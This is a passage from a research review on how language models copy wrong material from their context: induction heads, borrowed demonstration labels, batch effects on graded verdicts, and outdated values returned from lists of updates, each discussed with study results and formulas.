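Oskin also tested whether models could find a passage from a description that shared no words with it. They succeeded 95% of the time when the passage was at the front of the context window. At distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the success rate fell to between 0 and 16%, even in a model with 70 billion parameters. Shared wording therefore seems to matter more as a context gets longer, and two support calls about similar printers have a lot of wording in common.

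### Models with a separate copying component

If induction heads were the only way to copy, a model with fewer of them should copy less well. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found the opposite after adding a component that points to an earlier position and copies the token there. The model's prediction for the next token $v$ is a mixture:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

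The first distribution comes from the usual output layer and the second from the copying component. The model learns during training when to make $\lambda$ large.

Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without the copy-paste component, then tested them on random strings repeated once. When the total length was 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 active induction heads, compared with 4 in the copy-paste models. But the copy-paste models with access to the full context predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model had an average loss of 13.8 nats, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million. Guessing evenly among all 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a lower loss of 10.8 nats.

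On a simpler task, where each sequence repeats a single symbol, ordinary models with 135 million parameters reached only 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, while the copy-paste models solved the task at every vocabulary size. Godey and Artzi attribute the difference mostly to the output layer, which blocks over 99% of the training signal before it reaches the rest of the model. The copying component gives that signal another path.

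So counting induction heads is a poor way to judge how readily a model copies. These results don't settle whether better copying leads to more copying from the wrong place, because Godey and Artzi didn't measure that directly. But the copy-paste models matched or beat the ordinary ones at answering questions from documents mixed with irrelevant paragraphs, which is encouraging. The comparison is worth repeating on much larger models.

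### From a few tokens to a whole summary

Induction heads plausibly explain how "faded" could get into the second printer summary. They may also contribute to copy bias, where a model repeats an answer from a worked example instead of applying the rule, and to models attending to outdated values. But most of the evidence comes from random strings, single words and short lists. Summarizing a support call involves dozens of choices about what to include and how to phrase it, and a model could make each one through a different mechanism.

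Some copying doesn't need a match. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced the first A in a sequence of the form AB…A, so that the final token no longer matched anything. Induction heads kept between −1% and 4% of their push towards B, while other copying heads kept 7–26%. A word from the first call could therefore turn up in the second summary merely because it is in the context.

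Disabling a model's induction heads may not produce the right answer, because a model that stops copying still has to work out what to write instead. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports an experiment that disabled the 16 strongest induction heads in Pythia models. In two comparisons, accuracy on combinations already shown in the prompt fell from 66% to 26% and from 81% to 56%, so the models were copying less. But accuracy on new combinations rose only from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%.

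To show that induction heads caused a particular wrong summary, someone would have to intervene while the model was writing it. They could run the printer chat twice on an open model, once with faded pages in the first call and once with a squeaking printer. Just as the model was about to name the fault in the first run, they would replace its induction heads' outputs with those from the second. If the summary changed from "faded" to "squeaking", the heads were carrying the error. If it didn't, the error might still have come from the first call through other parts of the model. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so outsiders couldn't run this test on the forum user's custom GPT.

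## Answers borrowed from examples and neighbouring items in the same prompt

A support call contains so many details that it is hard to trace where each part of a summary came from. It is easier to spot copying from demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt that show the model what to do, because their answers in experiments are often a single word or number.

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning Through Neuron Pruning*, give this example:

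$$\text{New York} \rightarrow 2, \quad \text{Lyon} \rightarrow 1, \quad \text{Florida} \rightarrow \; ?$$

The numbers are vowel counts, so the answer is 3. A model with copy bias may answer 2 or 1, repeating a number given for another place name instead of counting the vowels.

Ali and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a copy whenever it matched the answer to one of the demonstrations. That probably overstates copying, because a model that can't count vowels will often guess 1 or 2 anyway. A more informative test is to change a demonstration's answer and see whether the model's answer changes too.

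In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether two older models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, could judge product reviews as positive or negative when one of the demonstrations in the prompt was the test review itself. GPT-J repeated that demonstration's label 91% of the time when the label was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. Because there were only two labels, the one wrong label cut the model's accuracy from 91% to 26%.

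It's debatable whether copying the label of an identical review is a mistake, since someone who labels a review in the prompt may want the model to use the same label again. Copying is more clearly a mistake when the demonstration only resembles the new input. In one example, the test review was "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price", and a demonstration read "This player is not worth any price". GPT-J gave the test review whichever label the demonstration had. More generally, wrong labels made little difference when the demonstrations were random reviews, but they did much more harm when the demonstrations were the reviews most similar to the test review.

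Lyu and colleagues made demonstrations without labelled data by giving random labels to sentences similar to the input. To reduce copying, they replaced each similar sentence with the one next to it in the source text. They also used synonyms as labels, such as "good" where the model had to answer "great". With one of their two scoring methods, these changes raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six datasets from 58.5% to 65.8%. The model scored 61% with no demonstrations, so the original ones had lowered its accuracy.

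### Removing neurons linked to copying

Ali and colleagues tried to remove copy bias from the model itself. They collected vowel-counting prompts on which a model had given a wrong answer that matched a demonstration. For each prompt they calculated the gap between the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of the demonstrations' answers $y_i$:

$$\Delta L = P(\text{correct}) - \sum_i P(y_i)$$

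They then scored each neuron (a single unit in the model's network) using a method called integrated gradients. They raised the neuron's value from zero to its normal level in 20 steps, and at each step measured how sensitive the gap was to a small change in that value. The neuron's score was the average sensitivity multiplied by its normal value.

Finally, they disabled the highest-scoring neurons in one layer. They tried removing between 1% and 10% of them and kept the setting that worked best on other vowel-counting prompts. The pruned models then had to do 18 different tasks, such as capitalising letters and giving antonyms. These are some of the accuracies:

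| Model and task | Demonstrations | Original model | Copying neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, capitals | 1 | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-2 Small, capitals | 2 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| OPT-350M, capitals | 1 | 24% | 51% | 23% |
| OPT-350M, capitals | 4 | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| BLOOM-560M, antonyms | 1 | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| BLOOM-560M, antonyms | 4 | 73% | 77% | 75% |

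The neurons were identified using a vowel-counting task, but removing them also helped with other tasks, which suggests that some of the machinery for copying is general. The practical benefit is less impressive, since adding a second demonstration helped GPT-2 Small far more than pruning, and removing random neurons gave about a third of the improvement from removing the selected ones. These results also come from very small, old models, although pruning improved Llama 2 and Llama 3 on judging film reviews and counting objects.

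### A test that separates copying from following the rule

*From Copying to Composition* uses made-up words so that copying and following the rule produce different answers. In one prompt, "big" adds the ending "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". A demonstration shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um", and the model has to complete "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while reusing the closest demonstration's endings gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so a model can't have learned them in training.

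The main measure compares the probabilities of these two answers:

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}} + p_{\text{correct}}}$$

Of 17 models, six scored at least 0.7, eight scored at most 0.3, and three were in between. The six that favoured the copy were five Pythia models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Size alone didn't determine the score, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. Qwen3-8B scored almost zero, and it wrote the correct word on 93% of prompts when it had no candidates to choose from.

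A model can score high and still write the copied answer on fewer than half of prompts. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.86 but wrote the copied word on only 7% of prompts. On 75% it made a different error, writing a word with just one ending. Pythia-12B wrote the copied word on 47% of prompts.

Deleting the closest demonstration made Pythia-2.8B prefer the correct answer, while deleting unrelated lines had almost no effect. That is good evidence that the wrong ending came from the demonstration.

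Further training can remove this preference. In one experiment, 3% of the training text for SmolLM2-1.7B consisted of synthetic documents that defined word endings and then asked for words that used them. After 50 million tokens, the model's copy score fell from 0.82 to nearly zero, and it wrote the correct word on 56% of prompts. By the end of training, it was almost always right. Ordinary passages that contained definitions did not have this effect.

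To suppress copying, the researchers trained a smaller version of SmolLM2 with a penalty on ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer. Those heads almost stopped attending to the closest demonstration's ending, but the model still never wrote the correct word. Pruning may have worked better for Ali and colleagues because GPT-2 Small could already capitalise letters when given two demonstrations, so weakening the copying could reveal that skill. SmolLM2 had not yet learned to combine the endings.

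The benefits of training were also narrow. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned the word-ending task from similar documents but showed no reliable improvement on other tests of combining rules. Another set of exercises taught SmolLM2-1.7B to use definitions from the prompt. The model became 17.6 percentage points more accurate at sorting questions into categories with made-up names, but its copy score on the word-ending test didn't change.

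### Training on similar and contrasting examples

Some developers train a model on prompts that each contain demonstrations, so that it will make better use of new ones later. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, found that the choice of demonstrations affects how much the model copies. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on translation from English. One method used random demonstrations, and another used those most similar to the sentence being translated.

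One experiment measured blind copying by putting a paraphrase of the new sentence among the demonstrations and shuffling all the translations, so that each was paired with the wrong sentence. A model that matches by similarity should reuse the translation now paired with the paraphrase. Overlap with any of the other translations counted as blind copying.

Copying by this measure decreased during training on random demonstrations but was higher after training on similar ones. The difference was modest and didn't appear consistently on real data. The measure is also flawed because one of the "other" translations is the correct one, so a model that ignores the demonstrations and translates well gets a higher copying score. This flaw probably doesn't explain the result, since the models trained on random demonstrations relied most on what they had learned in training and still had lower scores.

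Two outputs from ordinary, unshuffled prompts are more striking. A Qwen model trained on similar demonstrations was asked to translate "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" into Lithuanian, but produced the translation of a demonstration about how much lactose each tablet contains. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters was asked to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report. It wrote that Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison had been set alight during a riot, which was word for word the translation of a demonstration. The two English sentences shared little more than the word "Iraq".

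Models trained only on random demonstrations gained very little from a closely related one, so Malu and colleagues mixed random and similar demonstrations in training. Half of the training prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar demonstration among random ones. They also added paraphrases of the new sentence, with its correct translation, to a tenth of the prompts in the first two groups. The resulting models copied less and did well whether or not a close match was available. On the Iraq sentence, the model attempted a translation but rendered the study group as journalists.

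They argue that contrast within a single prompt teaches a model to identify the relevant demonstration. This is plausible, but their own comparison gives it little support, because a simple mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts worked just as well once they left out the paraphrases.

### Another patient's facts in a clinical note

A demonstration for a summarising task can be a whole document, full of facts that would be wrong in the new summary. *WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) describes a system that used GPT-4 to turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. The prompt contained up to three notes about other patients, one of which began with a 59-year-old Mr Fisher attending a routine follow-up. It also included instructions to use the notes to decide the structure and not to make up information. The system compared embeddings of the conversations to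 choose these notes, so the other patients were likely to have similar problems.

A doctor would probably notice Mr Fisher's name in someone else's note, but one of his symptoms would be much harder to notice if the other patient had a similar condition.

There seems to be no well-documented case in clinical or legal work of a demonstration's content appearing in the summary of a new document. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a model that puts one patient's follow-up appointment in another's discharge note, but the scenario is hypothetical and the text comes from training data, not a demonstration. The false NHS summary can't be counted as a documented case either, because nobody traced where its false content came from.

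The lack of cases is only weak evidence that this is rare, because outsiders seldom see the full prompt behind a faulty summary. Hospitals could test for it by putting an invented drug name in each example note. They could also replace the example notes with a template of headings and blank fields, which shows the structure without any patient's facts. Agents that retrieve past tasks as examples run a similar risk.

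### When other items change a verdict

When one prompt contains several items that each need an answer, the model's answer to one item can also draw on information from the others. Developers often batch items this way to save money, since the model has to process the instructions only once per batch. They assume that each item will get the same verdict as it would have alone.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this assumption on three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading students' short answers, and predicting star ratings from reviews. For each task, they divided 2,000 items at random into batches of 25, then repeated this with new random batches. The models had to rate every item, and the researchers turned each rating into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a student's answer was correct.

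One student correctly wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone and in one batch, but only partially correct in two other batches. It assigned each verdict a probability of at least 85%.

On harm and grading, regrouping the items changed an average of 14.8% of decisions for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 10.1% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. Some of this is ordinary instability, because rewording the instructions or renaming the items' labels also changed some decisions. But for the smaller models, the share of decisions that changed was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points higher with regrouping than with either of those edits. Only 2.9% to 3.9% of star ratings changed, probably because the reviews left less room for doubt.

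Regrouping items changes which neighbours an item has, the order of those neighbours and the item's own position in the batch. The order of the neighbours had the largest effect. Which items were in the batch accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation between groupings, measured on the underlying scores that the researchers inferred from the decisions.

Checking accuracy would miss most of this. If two runs have error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{AB}$ of the items, the share of decisions that differ is:

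$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

Suppose two grading runs are each wrong on 25% of items, but only 18% of items are wrong in both. Their accuracy is identical, but 14% of their decisions differ. In the experiment, a standard measure of agreement with human labels, which runs from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.033 for the smaller models when they graded in batches, but individual students' marks could still have changed.

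*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) reports similar changes when models decided which studies belonged in a research review. Moving from single studies to batches of 20 changed between 1.3% and 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's decisions and between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's, depending on the review. In one review, batching switched 85 of Llama's decisions from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right, but its overall score improved because the score gave extra weight to finding relevant studies.

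### Two routes of influence

When a model writes its verdict on the thirteenth item, it can read the texts of all 25 items and the twelve verdicts it has already written. Xie and Alanwar tested the effects of the texts and the earlier verdicts separately, by stopping the model just before it gave its verdict on a chosen item and editing the text it could read.

Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, depending on the model and task. Replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. Replacing both changed 9% to 22%, far less than the sum of the two separate effects. Part of the effect of each single edit may therefore come from verdicts that no longer fit the texts beside them.

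The content of the earlier verdicts matters too. Lowering each of them by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the model gave the same neighbours when it judged them alone changed only 2% to 12%.

### Influence is different from copying

None of this shows that the models copied verdicts from neighbouring items. A mediocre answer might get a lower mark because the one before it was excellent, which is almost the opposite of copying. Matching verdicts on neighbouring items are also common by chance, because there are only three to five possible ratings. A changed verdict shows that the batch had an effect, but it is a reproduction error only if it also fits the earlier material instead of the current item.

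Hida and colleagues' results fit the model comparing studies within a batch better than it copying answers between them. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant, batching made Llama include more studies. In the one review where 53% were relevant, batching cut the share Llama included by 25 percentage points. Llama may have tended to accept a moderate share of each batch, though one balanced review isn't enough to be confident. Telling Llama the true share of relevant studies did not change any of its 6,642 decisions in batches.

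Planting an unusual detail in one item could reveal copying here too, if the model had to give a short explanation with each verdict.

Invented content can also look borrowed. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted errors in academic papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir", and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 errors in a set of ten papers but only 4 of 144 in a set of 48. For the larger set, it listed phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which imitated the style of the planted phrases but appeared in none of the papers.

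This is weak evidence about the effect of batches. The study used one model, scored one run for each set-up and covered 60 papers. The model also had to fetch the papers from web links, so it may never have read many of them. It had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven, and the larger set was sent in batches of eight. One extra paper shouldn't make so much difference, so unread papers seem a more likely explanation than batch size.

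### Why voting repairs little

Xie and Alanwar found that grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict still left 52% to 60% of the verdict changes between groupings. It also required nine times as many grading runs.

They explain this with a simple model in which each item has a hidden score and passes if the score is above a threshold. Let $D$ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the batch. If half of the items pass, the share of decisions that differ between two groupings is:

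$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

The approximation holds when $D$ is small. Because of the square root, even a small influence on the scores changes many decisions. If the batch accounts for 1% of the variation, 4.5% of decisions differ, and if it accounts for 10%, 14.4% differ. Averaging the scores from nine independent batches would cut $D$ to a ninth, but the number of changed decisions only to about a third. A majority vote does worse than averaging because it discards how close each score was to the threshold. Reordering a batch keeps the same neighbours, so it can't remove the part of the effect that depends on which items they are.

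Using different neighbours each time doesn't solve the problem either. When the five smaller models judged an item in a single batch, the verdict differed from the one they gave the item alone in 16% of cases. The majority verdict across 15 different batches still differed in 12.6%, so many items consistently get a different verdict when judged with others. But judging items alone isn't always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority agreed with the human label on more than half of the disputed items.

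Smaller batches help only a little, since even batches of five changed 9% to 16% of decisions compared with judging items alone. The reliable way to remove the neighbours' influence is to put one item in each prompt. Many providers make this less expensive by charging a reduced rate for instructions stored from an earlier request. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens, each item takes 200, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. Ignoring output and the cost of storing the instructions, judging an item alone costs as much as 700 ordinary tokens, compared with 5,200 without the discount. A batch of 25 costs 400 tokens per item without the discount and 220 with it. Separate prompts are still more expensive, but the difference is small enough that exams and moderation cases should probably be judged one at a time.

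## Outdated values returned from a list of updates

A list of updates contains many answers to the same question, and only the latest is correct, whereas each item in a batch is a separate question with its own answer. Blood pressure readings, account balances and project deadlines change, but the old values stay in the record. An old-value error occurs when a model returns an earlier value of the right variable instead of its current one.

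Psychologists studied a similar problem in people long before language models existed. In proactive interference, earlier information makes later information of the same kind harder to retrieve, as when someone with a new phone number keeps giving out the old one. In retroactive interference, learning the new number makes the old one harder to recall. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) traces research on proactive interference back to Underwood in 1957. Wickens found in 1970 that the interference builds up over a run of similar material and eases when the category changes.

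*Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction* describes a short test of the effect. People read a block of four words, then a block of five, and have to remember only the second. They might then see the prompt "fish", for which the correct answer is "salmon". If the first block contained "trout", people recall "salmon" less often and sometimes answer "trout".

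### A list with up to 18,400 entries

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned this kind of test into a task for language models. A very short version might read:

> drink: tea; city: Oslo; drink: cocoa; tool: rake; city: Lima; tool: drill; drink: cider; city: Cairo; tool: saw

The model has to give the current value of each key, so the right answers are cider, Cairo and saw. "Cocoa" would be an old-value error. The real lists had 46 keys with 3 to 400 updates each, counting the first value as an update, so the longest had 18,400 entries. Each value was an ordinary word that fitted its key. The entries were in random order, except that no key came twice in a row.

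Wang and Sun tested about 35 models available by May 2025, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Accuracy fell as the number of updates per key, $n$, increased, and the fall was roughly log-linear:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log n$$

Under this rule, every doubling of $n$ lowers the score by the same number of percentage points, so going from 10 updates to 20 lowers it as much as going from 100 to 200. On the project page, Wang reports that GPT-4.1 scores 100% at 2 updates, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. The score falls by about 7 points per doubling between 2 and 12 updates and about 11 between 12 and 400, so the rule is only approximate.

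With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the current one. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back in the list. The 2026 revision of Wang and Sun's *Unable to Forget* reports that with the most updates, the wrong answers clustered on the earliest values.

### Testing whether length is to blame

More updates also make the prompt longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. To check this, Wang and Sun fixed the list at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys but scored below 5% with all 46. Prompt length can't explain that drop. But the number of old values per key didn't change either, so part of the difficulty may come from producing 46 answers at once.

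In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They asked about a single variable and used unrelated lines to keep the length constant while they changed the number of old values. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect with no old values and got worse as they added more. In 331 of its 333 failures, it returned an old value of the right variable, which Guo and colleagues call stale binding. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters stayed accurate with more old values but still made mistakes at 64, even though they answered every prompt of the same length correctly when it contained no old values. This is good evidence that the old values caused the failures, so these errors meet both conditions for a reproduction error.

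### Longer values and grouped lists

In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept 20 updates per key but made each value longer by joining several words, as in "AppleOrangeBanana". Every model scored below 40% with ten words per value, and most scored close to zero with forty.

Wang and Sun see this as further interference, by analogy with people, who find longer words harder to remember. But the model had to reproduce the whole string exactly, so longer values also gave it more chances to make a copying error. If a model gets each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a ten-word value right 35% of the time and a forty-word value right 1.5% of the time. Testing long values with no earlier updates would separate the two explanations, but Wang and Sun don't report such a test.

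The order of the list also matters. When Wang and Sun grouped the updates by key, with all the drinks in order and then all the cities, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain number of updates, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. The threshold differed between models and was higher for larger models in the same family. giantfish-fly reports in *PI-LLM Bench*, the page that hosts the test data, that most models with fewer than 600 billion parameters were confusing old and current values by 50 to 100 updates per key.

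A grouped list can be harder than a shuffled one because, according to that page, shuffling usually puts the current values near the end. With 100 updates per key, an average of about 45 entries follow a key's last value in a shuffled list, compared with 2,250 in a grouped list. For the first key in a grouped list, the figure is 4,500. The grouped test therefore combines interference with distance, so the sudden drop isn't clear evidence of a fixed limit on interference alone.

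### Telling the model to forget

People can deliberately set aside information when told it is out of date. Wang and Sun tried to get the same effect in language models by adding instructions late in the list, after most of the old values. In one version, they told the model to forget all previous updates to a particular key. At 100 updates per key, this raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and GPT-4.1-mini became less accurate.

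The instruction did change which wrong values the models gave. Their errors clustered on values listed just before the instruction, but only for the keys it named. Perhaps naming a key again drew the models' attention to the nearby values, although Wang and Sun didn't test this.

Telling the model to pay close attention to the following updates or announcing the start of a new stream of text also had little effect. When asked to work out which part of the list mattered before answering, models correctly identified the end of the list but were no better at retrieving the values.

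Inserting a fake exchange worked much better. Wang and Sun split the list 120 entries before the end and added a question about the current values, followed by a made-up reply in the model's name. A new user message then presented the remaining updates as a fresh task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45, even though all the old values were still in the context. Accuracy still fell as the number of updates increased.

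The method is too indiscriminate for most real uses because it discourages the model from using anything before the break, including values that may still be current. With 150 updates per key in random order, about 7% of keys, or three out of 46, would receive their last update before the final 120 entries.

When the data is a list of keys and values, ordinary software can solve the problem by keeping only the latest value of each key. The model would then read 46 entries instead of 18,400. This method is harder to apply to conversations, where a program may not detect that a remark changes an earlier one, and it fails if the user later asks about earlier values.

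Xie tried to build the remedy into the model with SleepGate, a system that detects entries that later ones have replaced and reduces the attention they get. It scored 99.5% with 5 outdated values and 97.0% with 10, while five comparison methods stayed below 18%. But the model had only 793,000 parameters, and the version with ordinary attention failed at every number of outdated values tested. Large models rarely fail with the fewest outdated values, so it's unclear whether SleepGate would help them.

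### Asking for the first value instead

Wang and Sun asked only for the latest values. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, also asked for the first ones, which tests retroactive interference. They tested 39 models, including GPT-5, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on lists with 46 keys and 3 to 300 values per key, and used the same lists for both questions.

On first-value questions, average accuracy was 94% with 3 values per key, 96% with 50, 73% with 100, 46% with 200 and 25% with 300. On last-value questions, it fell from 94% with 3 values to 3% with 300. Chattaraj and Raj also gave each model a score for the whole range, where $A(N)$ is its percentage accuracy with $N$ values per key:

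$$\text{score} = \int_{N=3}^{300} A(N)\, d\log_{10}(N+1)$$

A perfect model would score about 188. The average was about 155 for first values and 85 for last values, and all 39 models did better on first values.

They also classified the errors, using 15 further models that had completed only part of the test:

| Type of error | First-value questions | Last-value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
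| Gave another value of the right key | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Gave a value of a different key | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Gave a value that was not in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Gave a nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Returning an old value is the most common mistake on questions that ask for the last value, but missing answers are nearly as common. A missing answer doesn't reproduce earlier material, and it is easier to notice than an old value, which looks like a normal answer. More than 97% of the wrong responses gave no sign of uncertainty.

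### Where the two studies disagree

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference better. Model size and the length of the context window together explained 26% of the variation between 30 models, but only size had a significant effect. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in last-value scores, which was not significant.

This is weak evidence that size doesn't help with last values. Companies often keep their models' sizes secret, so Chattaraj and Raj used estimates. Some look implausible, such as 2.5 trillion parameters each for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Many of the models they tested also use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes total size a poor guide. The two results may not conflict statistically either. Explaining 6% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, and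 with 39 models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.52. The 26% in the other study corresponds to a correlation of 0.51, which is just inside that interval.

Wang and Sun report that invented values become increasingly common at high loads, but Chattaraj and Raj put them at 0.2% of last-value errors. The 0.2% figure combines all loads, so it could hide an increase at the highest loads. Wang and Sun's longest lists also had 400 values per key, compared with 300 in Chattaraj and Raj's. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap. Guo and colleagues found no invented values among Qwen2.5-7B's 333 failures, though their task asked about only one variable.

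Studies also conflict over which old value models return when there are few updates. Wang and Sun found mostly recent ones. In Chattaraj and Raj's lists with 3 values per key, the errors were mostly the earliest value. But accuracy at that load was 94%, so a few weak models may have produced most of the errors. Llama 3.2 1B's total score of 1.0 means it got at most about 5% right even at that load. Guo and colleagues' results favour recent values, since all seven of GPT-4o's errors with 64 old values were one of the two most recent.

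The largest disagreement is over whether a single capacity explains the results. Wang and Sun argue that it does, because accuracy falls in much the same way whether they add updates, keys or words per value. But different causes can produce curves of the same shape. Their argument would be more convincing if they showed that adding keys reduces, by a predictable amount, the number of updates a model can handle.

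Chattaraj and Raj argue for two separate processes, partly because the correlation between first-value and last-value scores was only 0.21. That correlation doesn't settle the question, because its 95% interval was −0.11 to 0.49 and many models scored near the maximum on first values, which makes a correlation harder to detect. A general preference for early text would also raise first-value scores and lower last-value scores, even if both depended on the same underlying ability. Chattaraj and Raj accept that their results can't rule out a single mechanism.

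### The comparison with human working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind and use it. Wang and Sun propose that a model's resistance to interference measures something similar, because people with a larger working memory tend to resist proactive interference better.

The analogy with human working memory has some support. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* attributes the limit on human working memory to interference between bindings, such as the link between an item and its position in a list. When a model returns an outdated value, the error looks like a confusion between bindings. The model's access to the whole list doesn't rule out the comparison, because working memory scores also predict how well people do on some tasks where all the information stays visible.

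In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the N-back task, a standard human test. The model sees a series of letters and has to decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. When N was 2, the models typically wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched the one 1 or 3 places earlier instead, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. People are prone to the same mistake. The earlier letters were all still in the models' input, and Gong's internal tests suggest that the models retained the information but failed to use it correctly.

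Other evidence counts against a close match with human memory. In comparable experiments with people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse, but in all 39 of Chattaraj and Raj's models, old information disrupted new information more. Instructions to forget also help people, but they barely helped the models.

The claim that people would do much better on the same task is poorly supported. *PI-LLM Bench* gives human accuracy as over 99% and refers readers to the paper, *Unable to Forget*, for exact numbers, but that paper reports no participants or human scores. The project page invites visitors to read the last values from a list on the screen, which tests reading more than memory.

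In a more typical human test, described in *Mechanisms of processing speed training and transfer effects across the adult lifespan*, people keep track of three digits through at most six replacements. Tracking 46 keys through 400 updates from memory would be vastly harder. If people could see the list, they could look for the last entry, but the test would no longer measure working memory in the usual sense. The experiments show that outdated information of the same kind can mislead both people and models, but not that models have a short-term store that fills up or that people would outperform them under equal conditions.

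### Differences between models

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest last-value score in Chattaraj and Raj's study, at 170.3. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 22.0, although it had a nearly perfect first-value score of 186.4. Chattaraj and Raj take this as a sign that reasoning helps a model recall early values but not recent ones.

The o1 result is strange, though. A model would score 22.0 if it got 100% at 3 values per key and zero from 10 onwards, assuming accuracy falls in a straight line between the loads tested. It would be surprising for o1 to fail completely at 10 values when it still gave every first value correctly at 300. A fault in the test could produce the same pattern, for example if long reasoning left no room for the answer. Wang and Sun had that problem with reasoning models, which they could test only up to about 100 updates. Reasoning improved accuracy in only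 one of their four comparisons.

Some of Chattaraj and Raj's other figures look odd too. Llama 3.2 3B got 0% of first values right with 3 values per key but 76% with 300. GPT-5 has the same overall first-value score as o1, even though its accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. The general advantage for first values is probably real, but the scores of individual models are less reliable.

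Newer models do much better on simple lists. When a list contained 256 old values of one variable, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it reasoned briefly before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. This weakens Wang and Sun's suggestion that poor resistance to interference is inherent in transformers. Tracking many variables at once still seems harder, since GPT-5 scored 99.2 out of 188 on last values in the test with 46 keys. None of these studies ran the list tests on the strongest models of late 2026.

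Qian (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, tested models on 2,000 dialogues, which are closer to everyday use than lists of words. The models recalled information well when none of it was outdated, but struggled when they had to ignore outdated information.

A multiple-choice test could make old-value errors look much rarer than they would be in a chat. When Guo and colleagues used some of these dialogues to ask Qwen2.5-7B about changed preferences, its accuracy was nearly the same for multiple-choice and open questions. But it returned an old preference in 82% of its failures on open questions, compared with 29% on multiple-choice ones. They also found that 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, still got current values wrong after reading long operational logs.

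## What happens inside the model when an old value wins

List tests can show that a model returned an old value instead of the current one, but not why. To find out, Guo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked inside several open models. They built a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM), in which a program sets every value and the order of the updates, so software can label each wrong answer as an old value, another variable's value or something else. The main part has 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes their preferences for meals, music or ways of learning.

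In the simpler list test, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers were old values. With four old values in the list, the newest accounted for 81% of these errors, compared with 25% if the model had picked an old value at random. With two old values, accuracy fell from 91% in 20-line prompts to 70% in 80-line prompts, although length alone caused no errors.

### Repeating an old value near the question

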